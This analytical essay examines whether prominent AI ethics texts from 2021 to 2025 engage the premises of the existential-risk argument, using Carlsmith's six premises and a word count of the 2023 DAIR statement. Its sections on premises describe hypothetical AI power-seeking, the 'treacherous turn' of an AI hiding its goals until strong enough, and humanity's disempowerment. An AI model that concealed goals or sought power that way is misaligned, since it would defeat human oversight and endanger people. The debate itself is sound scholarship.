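# How prominent AI ethics texts of 2021 to 2025 treat existential risk claims

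## The dispute and the texts it produced

Some AI researchers, company heads and philosophers hold that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. They call this an existential risk and want governments and laboratories to act on it now. Several of the best-known writers on AI ethics rejected the claim between 2023 and 2025 in a public statement, essays, a journal article and a trade book. People who work on AI risk complain that these writers criticize the motives of those who make the claim, the ideology behind it and the hype it feeds, without addressing the argument. Readers can check this complaint against the texts.

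The dispute is between two research communities. People in AI ethics work mainly on harms from AI already in use, such as face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong person, management software that cuts workers' pay, and low pay for the people who produce training data. People in AI safety work mainly on severe risks from more capable systems, above all the risk that humans lose control of them. The two communities overlap. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, signed the best-known open letter to come from the safety side, and safety organisations say that they care about bias and misinformation too. There is still real hostility between them. Bell, in a statement that Senator Chuck Schumer's office published, described "infighting" between groups concerned with long-term risk and groups concerned with near-term justice, and complained that it had presented the US Congress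 with a false choice.

### Google, the parrots paper and DAIR

In 2020 the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. With Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, and Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student there, they wrote a paper about large language models, the programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) objected to the race for ever larger models. It argued that such models require a great deal of money and energy and pick up the prejudices of the web pages they are trained on. It also argued that because the output is fluent, readers credit the models with understanding they do not have. "Stochastic parrot" was the paper's name for such a program, which strings likely words together without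 understanding them. The 14-page paper, which was not about human extinction, appeared in March 2021 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

Google's managers had wanted their staff to withdraw the paper or take their names off it, and Gebru had left by the time it appeared. The biography on the site of DAIR, the research institute she later founded, says Google fired her in December 2020 for raising discrimination in the workplace, while Google maintains that she resigned, as Business Insider reported. Mitchell was ousted in February 2021. Samy Bengio, who had managed both, resigned that April, according to Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021), in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*. The dispute is still visible in the paper's author list, where the fourth name is "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender (2022), in the slides of a talk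 on the paper, named six collaborators, including Mitchell, which makes seven people for a paper with four listed authors. This explains the phrase "the listed authors" in the title of the reply that the four published two years after the paper.

Gebru launched DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, on 2 December 2021, with money from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. She wanted a place to study AI outside the influence of the large technology companies. "AI needs to be brought back down to earth," she said in DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021). She argued that people had raised it to a superhuman level, which made it seem inevitable and beyond anyone's control. She made this objection a year before ChatGPT's release, so it did not originate as a response to the open letters of 2023.

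Alex Hanna, a sociologist who had worked at Google under Gebru and then under Mitchell, left on 2 February 2022 to become DAIR's director of research. In their farewell letters, published in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales*, Hanna and Baker (2022) accuse the company of maintaining racial inequality in its workforce. Two of the people who would later respond to the warnings about extinction had therefore lost their jobs at a leading AI company after criticising its work, and another had resigned in protest. This partly explains the tone of their responses when heads of such companies began to warn about future AI, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

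### The two letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, in November 2022, and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has campaigned since 2014 against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter dated eight days after GPT-4's release. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the companies did not agree to one quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter's requests to lawmakers included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm and public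 money for safety research.

The letter turns on four questions. "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" is followed by one about automating away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones. Then the scale changes: should we develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and should we risk "loss of control of our civilization"? The questions about propaganda and jobs could have come from an AI ethics workshop. The words "extinction" and "existential" appear nowhere in the body of the letter. Nor do the steps by which a machine cleverer than people would come to harm them. For those a reader has to follow the notes, which cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a long report by Joseph Carlsmith on whether AI that seeks power is an existential risk. Anyone who answered only what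 stood on the page had very little of the extinction argument to answer. (By extinction argument I mean the chain of premises that leads from building very capable AI to the death or permanent disempowerment of humanity.)

The same notes cite *Stochastic Parrots* as evidence that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, although *Stochastic Parrots* denies that such systems understand anything. The letter leaked before FLI meant to publish it, and by the night of 28 March it had more than 1,100 signatures, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. By 5 May FLI counted 27,565. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk. Musk's signature affected how the letter was received, since his foundation had given FLI about €3.5 million in 2021 and was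 its largest listed donor, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* pointed out.

Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" in a way that suited FLI's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). On 31 March, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell published their joint reply through DAIR, arguing that the harms of AI are happening now and are caused by the people and companies that deploy it.

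The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its own defence, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), on the same day. Its staff proposed the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of power, which partly answers Mitchell's complaint about the threshold. They listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to labour among harms that "merit work to solve". They also stated their assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across most tasks, is possible and may come sooner than many expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". The definition of AGI is also disputed, a point some of the ethics writers emphasise.

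Two months later the safety side followed its questions with a one-sentence conclusion, the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The 22-word statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by its release on 30 May 2023, including Bengio, fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It gives no reason for thinking that AI could cause extinction. The center wanted it short, to make the worry easier to voice and to show how many experts shared it. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the world also had to grapple with immediate risks such as misinformation. Goudarzi (2023),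 reporting for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted a tweet from the day of the release in which Bender compared the signatories to people who scream about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices.

### Two meanings of "existential risk"

In everyday use, an existential risk is a risk that all humans die. Bostrom, who brought the term into academic use in the early 2000s, also applied it to any event that permanently ruins humanity's long-term potential. In his sense, a world dictatorship that could never fall would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody, but a plague that killed nine people in ten would not be one if humanity eventually recovered.

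The wider sense depends on a view of what humanity's potential is, and people disagree about that because their values differ. Bostrom and others who share his outlook have imagined vast numbers of people, some of them digital minds, living across the galaxy. A critic can find that future repellent, refuse to count its loss as a catastrophe, and still think it likely that AI will kill everyone alive, while another might find the future attractive and the danger far-fetched. A passage that attacks "existential risk" may therefore be criticizing a theory of value without addressing whether machines could kill us.

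The center's sentence uses the word "extinction", so it keeps the everyday sense. FLI's phrase about losing control of civilisation fits Bostrom's sense, since people might lose control and survive. Writers on the ethics side often use the term even more loosely. When Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, Democracy Now! headlined its interview with her *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), where "existential risk" means roughly "the danger that ought to worry you". In the interview she called the claims about AI and human survival overblown, so her view has not changed since 2023.

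### The texts and the reasons for choosing them

The replies grew longer after the two letters. In August 2023, *Scientific American* published an opinion essay of about a thousand words by Hanna and Bender, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", and later printed it under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

In April 2024 Gebru and Émile Torres published an article in the peer-reviewed online journal *First Monday*. Torres is a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction who once belonged to the longtermist circle they now attack. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The two had coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for an online magazine, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* It stands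 for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. According to the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the article traces the ambition to build AGI through these movements back to Anglo-American eugenics. In May 2025 Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con: How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want*, a book for general readers.

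The core texts are the DAIR statement, the *Scientific American* essay, the TESCREAL article and *The AI Con*. Related texts include Torres's newspaper and magazine essays on whether AI could kill everyone, Bender's shorter pieces, and work by other AI ethics writers from the same years. All of these address the extinction claim or the people who make it, and the four core texts are among those that safety researchers complain about. *Stochastic Parrots* is background. It shaped how its authors think about language models, but it appeared in 2021 and can't fairly be faulted for not answering letters from 2023.

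How much it matters that a text leaves out an argument should depend on its length and genre. Four people replying to an open letter within days, on a single web page, cannot be expected to take apart a long argument that the letter itself had not laid out. A magazine essay has a little more space. A book has all the space it needs, so if *The AI Con* gives no reason to doubt a premise, that is much stronger evidence for the complaint than the same gap in the statement. The TESCREAL article is harder to judge because Gebru and Torres set out to explain where the goal of AGI came from, and one can write that history well without asking whether an AGI would be dangerous.

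The four texts also share authors. Bender co-wrote the statement, the essay and the book, Gebru the statement and the TESCREAL article, and Hanna the essay and the book. A habit of argument found in all four may therefore belong to a few friends and colleagues rather than to AI ethics as a field. Choosing texts because they are famous and annoyed the other side probably also favours polemic. A sample of the authors' tweets and podcasts would very likely show more mockery and less argument, while academic sceptics would supply less polemic. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, has spent years disputing the growth assumptions and probability estimates that claims about existential risk depend on.

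## The safety-side complaint and the argument it says is ignored

The fullest written version of the complaint is *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024). Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has followed AI's effects on society for more than ten years and places himself mostly on the safety side, set out a case that AI could wipe out humanity and asked why so many AI ethicists dismiss it. He thought it reasonable to expect them to explain where the case goes wrong. He wrote that they "rarely provide such explanations" and that the counterarguments they do offer "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". He inferred that they have no strong arguments, since otherwise it would be puzzling that they "so consistently present weak ones or none at all".

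Häggström gives little evidence for so broad a claim. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell who worked at Google), who called it "just science fiction" in a public debate. His "typical example" of arguments that fell apart is an October 2023 panel debate between the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and himself, so he is judging a debate he took part in. He cites nothing by Bender or Hanna. Near the end, he accuses Gebru and Torres of misquoting Hinton. Hinton had ranked the threat from machines much smarter than people above the harm that biased systems do, but had added that this harm is already occurring and must "be confronted urgently". Häggström calls their omission of that last clause malicious. This charge is about honest quotation, and it could be true of an article that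 also argued well about the premises.

Häggström then speculates about psychology. Speakers who open every talk with a joke about the Terminator films may come to believe the whole subject is silly. Writers who see every social question as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups may find it hard to take in a danger that would kill everybody alike. He also blames his own side, himself included, for appealing to people who might live millions of years from now when it could have said simply that everyone alive today may die within years. He calls all this the most speculative part of the essay and puts it after several pages on the premises, which is the order safety people want their critics to follow.

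Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, list four ways the AI ethics and AI safety communities can treat each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalized coexistence and critical bridging. They consider critical bridging one of the most viable. Häggström also wants the two sides to unite, against people who would let AI companies race ahead unrestricted. The abstract of the book chapter version of his paper, *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), attributes the conflict mostly to misunderstandings.

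Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds a good deal of AI safety research, has its own version of the complaint. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who doubts the extinction claim and is a self-described "proud critic" of the movement, states it frankly in *Motivation gaps* (2024). The post calls a lot of the criticism the movement receives "hostile, or lazy" and unlikely to convince a believer. It imagines a school-leaver who reads about AI risk and looks for the other side. Her top search result calls the idea bunk and turns to near-term harms without offering an argument against the risk.

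But titotal draws a different conclusion from Häggström's. People who think AI may kill everyone have strong reasons to write long and careful articles, and some can make a living at it; titotal puts the money behind AI safety at half a billion dollars. People who think the danger is remote usually have something better to do. Those who write about it anyway tend to do so out of anger, dislike or amusement, and it shows in the writing. Critics would therefore produce a lot of bad articles whether or not AI is dangerous. As titotal admits, there are exceptions. Climate change deniers are also unalarmed, but they have a large literature because fossil fuel companies had profits to protect. Still, the explanation is good enough to block Häggström's inference, so if the famous ethics texts argue badly, that is very weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

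Safety people who say that their critics never offer arguments have also partly chosen which critics to notice. When titotal was writing, one hostile magazine piece had set off mass discussion among effective altruists, while Thorstad's peer-reviewed criticism of the idea of runaway AI progress got modest approval and a few comments.

### No arguments, few arguments or bad arguments

In a few sentences, Häggström claims that ethicists give no arguments against the premises, that they seldom do, and that the ones they give are weak. These claims need different evidence. In this report, a premise argument is a passage that gives a reason to think a particular premise of the extinction argument is false or doubtful.

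The claim that a text contains no arguments against the premises of the existential risk case is false if the text contains one, however short or weak. The claim that it contains few requires a comparison, and a fair one is the space the same text gives to the motives, ideology and hype of the people it criticizes. The complaint fails for that text if its arguments against the premises take up about as much space, and stands if they amount to two sentences in a long chapter. Readers can settle this by counting, provided they decide beforehand what to count.

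Counting can't show whether the arguments are bad. Evidence against that claim would be an argument that should make a careful reader less confident in some premise and that a well-informed believer can't answer with a stock reply, even if it isn't decisive. Häggström discusses one attempt by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argued that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be able to work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. He replies that they confuse facts with values, since a machine can know what people call wrong without sharing their values. He may well be right, but Müller and Cannon did not ignore the argument.

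A text can't both lack arguments about the premises and contain bad ones, so anyone who complains about it has to say which fault they mean. Otherwise the complaint could never be refuted, because they could call any argument they were shown bad or, if it was good, say that there are few like it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Häggström's short version of the extinction argument is that machines vastly better than people at whatever it takes to control the world are possible, that people could build them fairly soon, and that they may put other goals ahead of human welfare unless we make sure their goals fit ours. A longer list of premises makes it easier to see which premise an objection disputes. The best-known list is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the Future of Life Institute cited in the notes to its letter. Carlsmith wrote the report while working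 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety, and has since moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model Claude (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Other safety writers use his list as a point of reference. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) has a table that matches its own claims with his premises.

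Carlsmith argues that because power is useful for almost any purpose, an agent that plans well will tend to want it, whatever else it wants. He contrasts this with ordinary technological accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI with the wrong goals would work against the people trying to stop it.

His premises concern what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out, and its model of the world is accurate enough to represent what it would gain from power over people. The definition does not use the word AGI or require the systems to be good at everything.

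Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, did the same while working for the company Good Judgment. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise, and Carlsmith reported the figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
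|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
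| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six together | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith got his total by multiplying the probabilities of his six premises: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 is about 0.051. If any premise is certainly false, the product is zero, but doubting a premise only lowers it. Changing only the figure for alignment difficulty, to 10 per cent, gives a total of about 1.3 per cent. Changing only the figure for disempowerment, to 5 per cent, gives about 0.6 per cent. The total can also rise without any change of opinion about how dangerous APS systems are. A reader who becomes certain that these systems are coming and that companies want them, and who keeps Carlsmith's other figures, gets nearly 10 per cent.

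The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith that people will build such systems and have trouble aligning them, but much lower probabilities that the trouble would end in disaster. Their 1 per cent estimate is a separate judgement, since multiplying their six figures gives about 0.2 per cent. Their written reasons didn't change Carlsmith's view much, though the result made him somewhat more sceptical of it.

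Using low and high guesses for each premise, Carlsmith got totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he wrote that his central figure moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that it now stood above 10 per cent. He also warned that long lists of premises can push a total down artificially, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. The total also covers only one route to catastrophe. Someone might, for instance, deploy a dangerous system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. Refuting one premise would therefore rule out what Carlsmith sees as the main route, and he says that he would then feel "a *lot* less worried", but a few other routes would remain.

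### What an objection to each premise looks like

A critic who disputes feasibility has to explain why nobody will be able to build APS systems, or at least not by 2070. Thorstad comes close. He argues that any path to better AI "will eventually bump up against resource constraints and the laws of physics", and *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) quotes him with approval. But he is arguing against the claim that AI will improve faster and faster until it exceeds us by as much as we exceed mice. Even if chips ran short before that point, there might be enough to build a system that beats the best humans at hacking, which could be enough for Carlsmith. Lists of a current model's mistakes are weaker objections. When the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas collected reasoning errors by GPT-4 in 2023, Häggström answered that people make such errors too. A critic who relies on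 these errors also has to explain why later models will keep making them.

Carlsmith himself raised the best objection to the premise about incentives, which is that a collection of narrow, specialised programs may do the valuable work just as well as a system that plans and understands power. This possibility accounted for most of the 20 per cent chance he gave that the premise is false. Companies have since begun selling AI agents that plan and act, so anyone who raises the objection now has to explain why these products will fail or stay limited.

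A critic can argue that ordinary engineering makes alignment much less difficult. Developers can train hard against any power-seeking they observe and test a system before releasing it, and the threat of lawsuits and regulation gives them reason to be careful. Häggström, following Bostrom, answers that a clever system might hide its goals until it is strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Carlsmith takes this seriously but thinks it a fairly specific behaviour, since the system would have to care about what happens after the test, expect to gain from release, and fool people who are looking for this kind of deception. These arguments address whether alignment is difficult, whereas the remark that billionaires pay for alignment research does not, though it may be of interest for other reasons.

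Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking sets a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and more than his figure of about $770 billion for Chernobyl. A critic can object that smaller accidents would come first and that companies and governments would react to them. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* reconstructs and assesses one argument of this kind, "Checkpoints for Intervention". Carlsmith also expects warnings, and they account for a good part of the 35 per cent probability he gives to this premise being false. He is pessimistic because he thinks less responsible developers would use the systems regardless, and that the others would feel pressure to keep up.

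The superforecasters cut Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment by a factor of eight, their steepest reduction, and his own report contains many possible objections to it. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to large organisations with AI of their own. To get more computing power it must steal, buy or manufacture it, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. Countries have also turned away from technologies that looked irresistible, such as human cloning. Carlsmith replies that no single machine has to take over, just as humans dominate chimpanzees without any one person ruling the world. He adds that safe systems may cost more or do less than risky ones, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage, and that misaligned systems may behave well for years after their release because rebellion isn't yet worth the risk.

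Carlsmith doubts that a future run by machines would turn out well, or that any sufficiently intelligent mind comes to want what is right. He says a program built to lose at chess will not, as it grows smarter, come to see that it ought to win. The superforecasters gave only a 40 per cent probability to the premise that such a future would be a catastrophe, but he was disinclined to defer to them because he thinks the question is substantially one of ethics.

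Criticism of longtermism as a theory of value bears only on the premise about catastrophe. None of the six premises mentions extinction, so getting from them to the Center for AI Safety's statement requires a further reason to think that the machines would kill us. Carlsmith gives one in passing. Even if the machines didn't hate people, killing them might be useful if they threatened the machines' plans or competed with them for resources.

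### The assumptions that Bareis and colleagues found

Some objections question what people take for granted in stating the premises, without contradicting any of them. Bareis and colleagues at the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology looked for such assumptions in academic papers on existential risk from AI. They searched two large journal databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and ended with 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the researchers read each paper.

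Bareis and colleagues found that many papers present people and machines as rivals and use games and benchmarks to compare them. They write that AGI "remains notoriously ill-defined". A considerable share of authors tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware, often without evidence that this can happen. Authors commonly treated the date and likelihood of catastrophe as calculable, and some described a sudden leap past human control. Almost nobody discussed the chips, money, ownership and politics on which any future AI depends. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are speculative "wishful worries", a phrase they take from another author, and that policymakers need not give them priority.

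Not all of this applies to Carlsmith. None of his six premises requires a conscious machine. He defines the systems he has in mind, if loosely, and argues that humanity could lose control even if AI improves gradually. He also discusses chip factories and competition between developers. Yet his 65 per cent for feasibility comes from a personal forecast that he does not defend in the report, and feasibility is the premise that limits on chips and energy would affect most. He also sets aside scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, the sort of danger that Bareis and colleagues, like many ethics writers, most want discussed.

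An unstated assumption may still be true. If 81 papers leave out the supply of chips, that is a reason to trust their forecasts less. To dispute a premise, a critic must also argue that chips will run short and explain why a shortage would keep people from building dangerous systems. Thorstad tries to do this, and Bareis and colleagues mostly rely on him for it.

Their objection to numbers does apply to Carlsmith. They think that probabilities lend an "aura of perceived objectivity" to speculation and give authors the standing of experts. His six percentages are guesses, and a newspaper reader who sees "5 per cent" won't see the range from 1 to 40 behind it. He asks readers to hold the figures "very lightly" and says he prefers them to phrases like "significant risk" because they make it easier to disagree productively. The superforecasters' column does show where the disagreement lies. The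 superforecasters accept that the machines will be built and may be hard to align, but doubt that people would fail to stop them.

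## Sorting passages by kind, with the 2023 DAIR statement as the worked case

Anyone who wants to know how much of a text deals with the premises can sort its sentences and count the words in each pile. The method works by hand on a single page and, with more patience, on a book chapter. Headlines, footnotes and an editor's insertions stay out of the count. The rest breaks into sentences, and a question that follows a colon counts as a sentence of its own. Each sentence then goes to one of nine kinds, according to what its main clause does:

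- premise argument: a reason to doubt a particular premise;
- concept objection: a complaint that a term the argument needs, such as AGI or intelligence, is too ill-defined to support any claim;
- bare dismissal: a remark that the risk is imaginary or fantastical, with no reason given;
- motive: who gains from the warning, or from the race to build AI;
- ideology: which school of thought the warning comes from;
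- hype: how the warning inflates what AI can do or misleads the public about it;
- present harms: damage AI does now, offered as the better object of concern;
- proposals: what people, companies or governments ought to do;
- other: news, background and courtesies.

Many sentences could fit more than one kind. They can be sorted by whether they would still count against the extinction claim if the person who made it gained nothing by it and belonged to no movement. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that the pause letter set priorities that benefit FLI's supporters. This remark is about motive, because it would not apply if a retired professor with no stake in the matter had written the same letter. Thorstad's point about resource constraints would still count, because chips run short regardless of who makes the claim.

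Bare dismissals also pass the test, because calling a danger imaginary denies it no matter who raised it. They still need to be checked for whether they give a reason. A sentence that fails the test may be true and worth printing, because it tells readers about the people who make the claim or how they talk.

### The statement, paragraph by paragraph

The counts here come from Moisés Sbardelotto's complete Portuguese translation of the DAIR statement by Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023). The Brazilian site IHU published the translation on 3 April. It has 817 words in 22 sentences, excluding the translator's bracketed notes. Portuguese usually takes a few more words than English (one sentence has 24 in the translation and 18 in the original), so the shares would be slightly different in the English. The quotations are from the English original.

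DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* opens with a two-sentence summary under its title. The first is a present-harms sentence, which says that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. The second is a proposal that regulators concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The summary does not mention that the pause letter was about future systems.

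The next sentence reports the letter's publication, its demand and its signatories, including Elon Musk, "one of the world's richest men". That phrase may hint at motive, but the main clause is news, so all 57 words count as "other".

The next sentence is the longest in the statement, at 75 words. The statement agrees with a number of the letter's recommendations, including systems to mark synthetic media, and notes that its authors had proposed such measures in *Stochastic Parrots*. But it says that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow these recommendations and steer discussion towards the risks of "imagined 'powerful digital minds'" (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, 2023). The sentence belongs under hype because the accusation is in the main clause and the agreement is in a subordinate one, although a disinterested person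 can also frighten people, and can be right to.

The next sentence of the 2023 DAIR statement is an ideology charge. It calls the risks "hypothetical" and says they are the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" that ignores the harms AI does today. The charge doesn't apply to everyone who makes the extinction claim, since someone could make it out of concern for her grandchildren and have no opinion on the year 3000.

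The DAIR statement lists three ongoing harms in 69 words: worker exploitation and "massive data theft"; the spread of synthetic media, which it says reproduces oppression and damages the supply of information; and the concentration of power in a few hands. It says the FLI letter addresses none of these, which is too strong. FLI's first question was about machines flooding information channels with propaganda, and the statement had just praised the letter's proposal on watermarks. FLI also wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, which is at least a remark about concentrated power. The charge does hold for exploited workers and stolen data, which the letter doesn't mention.

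The authors next say they were not surprised to see the letter come from a longtermist organisation. They describe the Future of Life Institute as broadly aligned with a vision in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people. They were dismayed by the number of computing professionals who signed and by the favourable press coverage. This passage is a single 69-word sentence, and all of it counts as ideology.

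The DAIR statement next warns against distracting ourselves with "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". It does not explain what makes the apocalypse a fantasy, so this 25-word passage is a bare dismissal. Its footnote, which is not included in the word count, makes a fair complaint. FLI's fifth note lists eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society has paused, and the DAIR statement objects that eugenics has done real damage since the nineteenth century and continues today.

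Two sentences then criticise the letter's language. According to the statement, inflating the abilities of automated systems and describing them as if they were people "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being behind the synthetic media". It also leads people to trust ChatGPT uncritically and "misattributes agency" by treating the program as the one who acts. The statement adds that accountability belongs to the builders, not the artefacts. The two sentences on language are sorted under hype and the remark on accountability under proposals, though the hype sentences are the most disputable in the text.

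Most of the second half of the DAIR statement is about policy. It calls for rules that make it always clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and that require companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. It also says builders should be accountable for what their products put out. The statement agrees with FLI that unelected technology leaders should not decide these matters, but it also objects to leaving them to academics enjoying an "AI summer" with close financial ties to Silicon Valley. That sentence is classed under motive because it concerns financial ties. The statement says the people most affected by AI systems should have a say: migrants at digitally guarded borders, women whom the state forces to wear particular clothes, workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies take, and gig workers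 struggling to pay their bills.

The authors also refuse to "adapt" to a future that a privileged few have chosen. They write that we should build "machines that work for us", and that the race towards ever larger experiments is "not a preordained path" but a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive". They end by saying that it is time to act, but against "very real and very present exploitative practices" rather than "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'". Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, reported this ending with evident sympathy and went further, calling worry about a robot apocalypse a red herring at a time when police use of face recognition had helped to frame an innocent man.

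| Kind | Sentences | Words | Share | Words after recount | Share after recount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise argument | 0 | 0 | 0% | 56 | 7% |
| Concept objection | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Bare dismissal | 2 | 44 | 5% | 44 | 5% |
| Motive | 3 | 137 | 17% | 137 | 17% |
| Ideology | 2 | 97 | 12% | 97 | 12% |
| Hype | 3 | 131 | 16% | 75 | 9% |
| Present harms | 3 | 122 | 15% | 122 | 15% |
| Proposals | 8 | 229 | 28% | 229 | 28% |
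| Other | 1 | 57 | 7% | 57 | 7% |
| Total | 22 | 817 | 100% | 817 | 100% |

On the first count, Gebru and colleagues give no reason to doubt any premise. They come close to a concept objection with the words "so-called AI", but never say that a term is too vague to use. Passages on motive, ideology and hype take up 365 words (45 per cent), and those on present harms and proposals take up 351 (43 per cent). So safety people are right that the statement leaves the argument unanswered, but they are wrong if they remember it only as an attack on FLI, because its largest single part is a list of proposals.

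### Recounting the two sentences on language

A defender of the statement could argue that its two sentences about inflated abilities and misattributed agency do dispute a premise. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that make and carry out plans. If seeing an agent in such a system is a mistake, it is a mistake no matter who makes it, so the sentence on agency passes the disinterested-person test. Read generously, the sentence on inflated abilities means that the machines can do less than FLI supposes.

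The case against is that neither sentence gives a reason. The statement cites *Stochastic Parrots* for support, but on the impression that fluent text makes on readers, and Carlsmith's argument does not require a sentient being behind the text. The point about agency also concerns who is to blame for the output of systems like ChatGPT, which in March 2023 mostly answered questions. A company can be fully responsible for a program that makes plans, as companies now are for the agents they sell.

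Counting both sentences as premise arguments raises that category from zero to 56 words, about 7 per cent, and lowers the three kinds of charge from 45 to 38 per cent. The charges still take up more than five times as many words as the arguments. This count shows that the statement contains some argument, but not that it contains much.

The sentence about the "preordained path" is a weaker candidate for a premise argument. FLI already agreed that companies could stop the race, since it was asking them to, so saying that people choose the race doesn't dispute FLI's position, even if it sounds like a denial that the race must end in disaster. And if profit drives the race, that supports Carlsmith's premise that companies have strong incentives to build such systems. Even with this sentence counted alongside the other two, the total would be 94 words, under 12 per cent.

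### What the letter gave them to answer

The pause letter can be sorted the same way, by looking for reasons to believe a premise instead of reasons to doubt it, and for bare assertions instead of bare dismissals. The letter has 613 words without its notes and signatures. Proposals take up 375 of them (61 per cent), FLI's questions about propaganda and jobs take up 23, and the hopeful closing paragraph about an "AI summer" takes up 74.

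That leaves 141 words on the danger itself. In 81 of these, the Future of Life Institute asserts or suggests a risk without giving a reason. It says that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, citing "extensive research" in a footnote. It quotes a set of principles according to which advanced AI could mean a profound change in the history of life on Earth. It also asks about nonhuman minds that might replace us and about losing control of our civilisation. In the remaining 60 words, it gives reasons in two sentences. One is that labs are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". The other is that current systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

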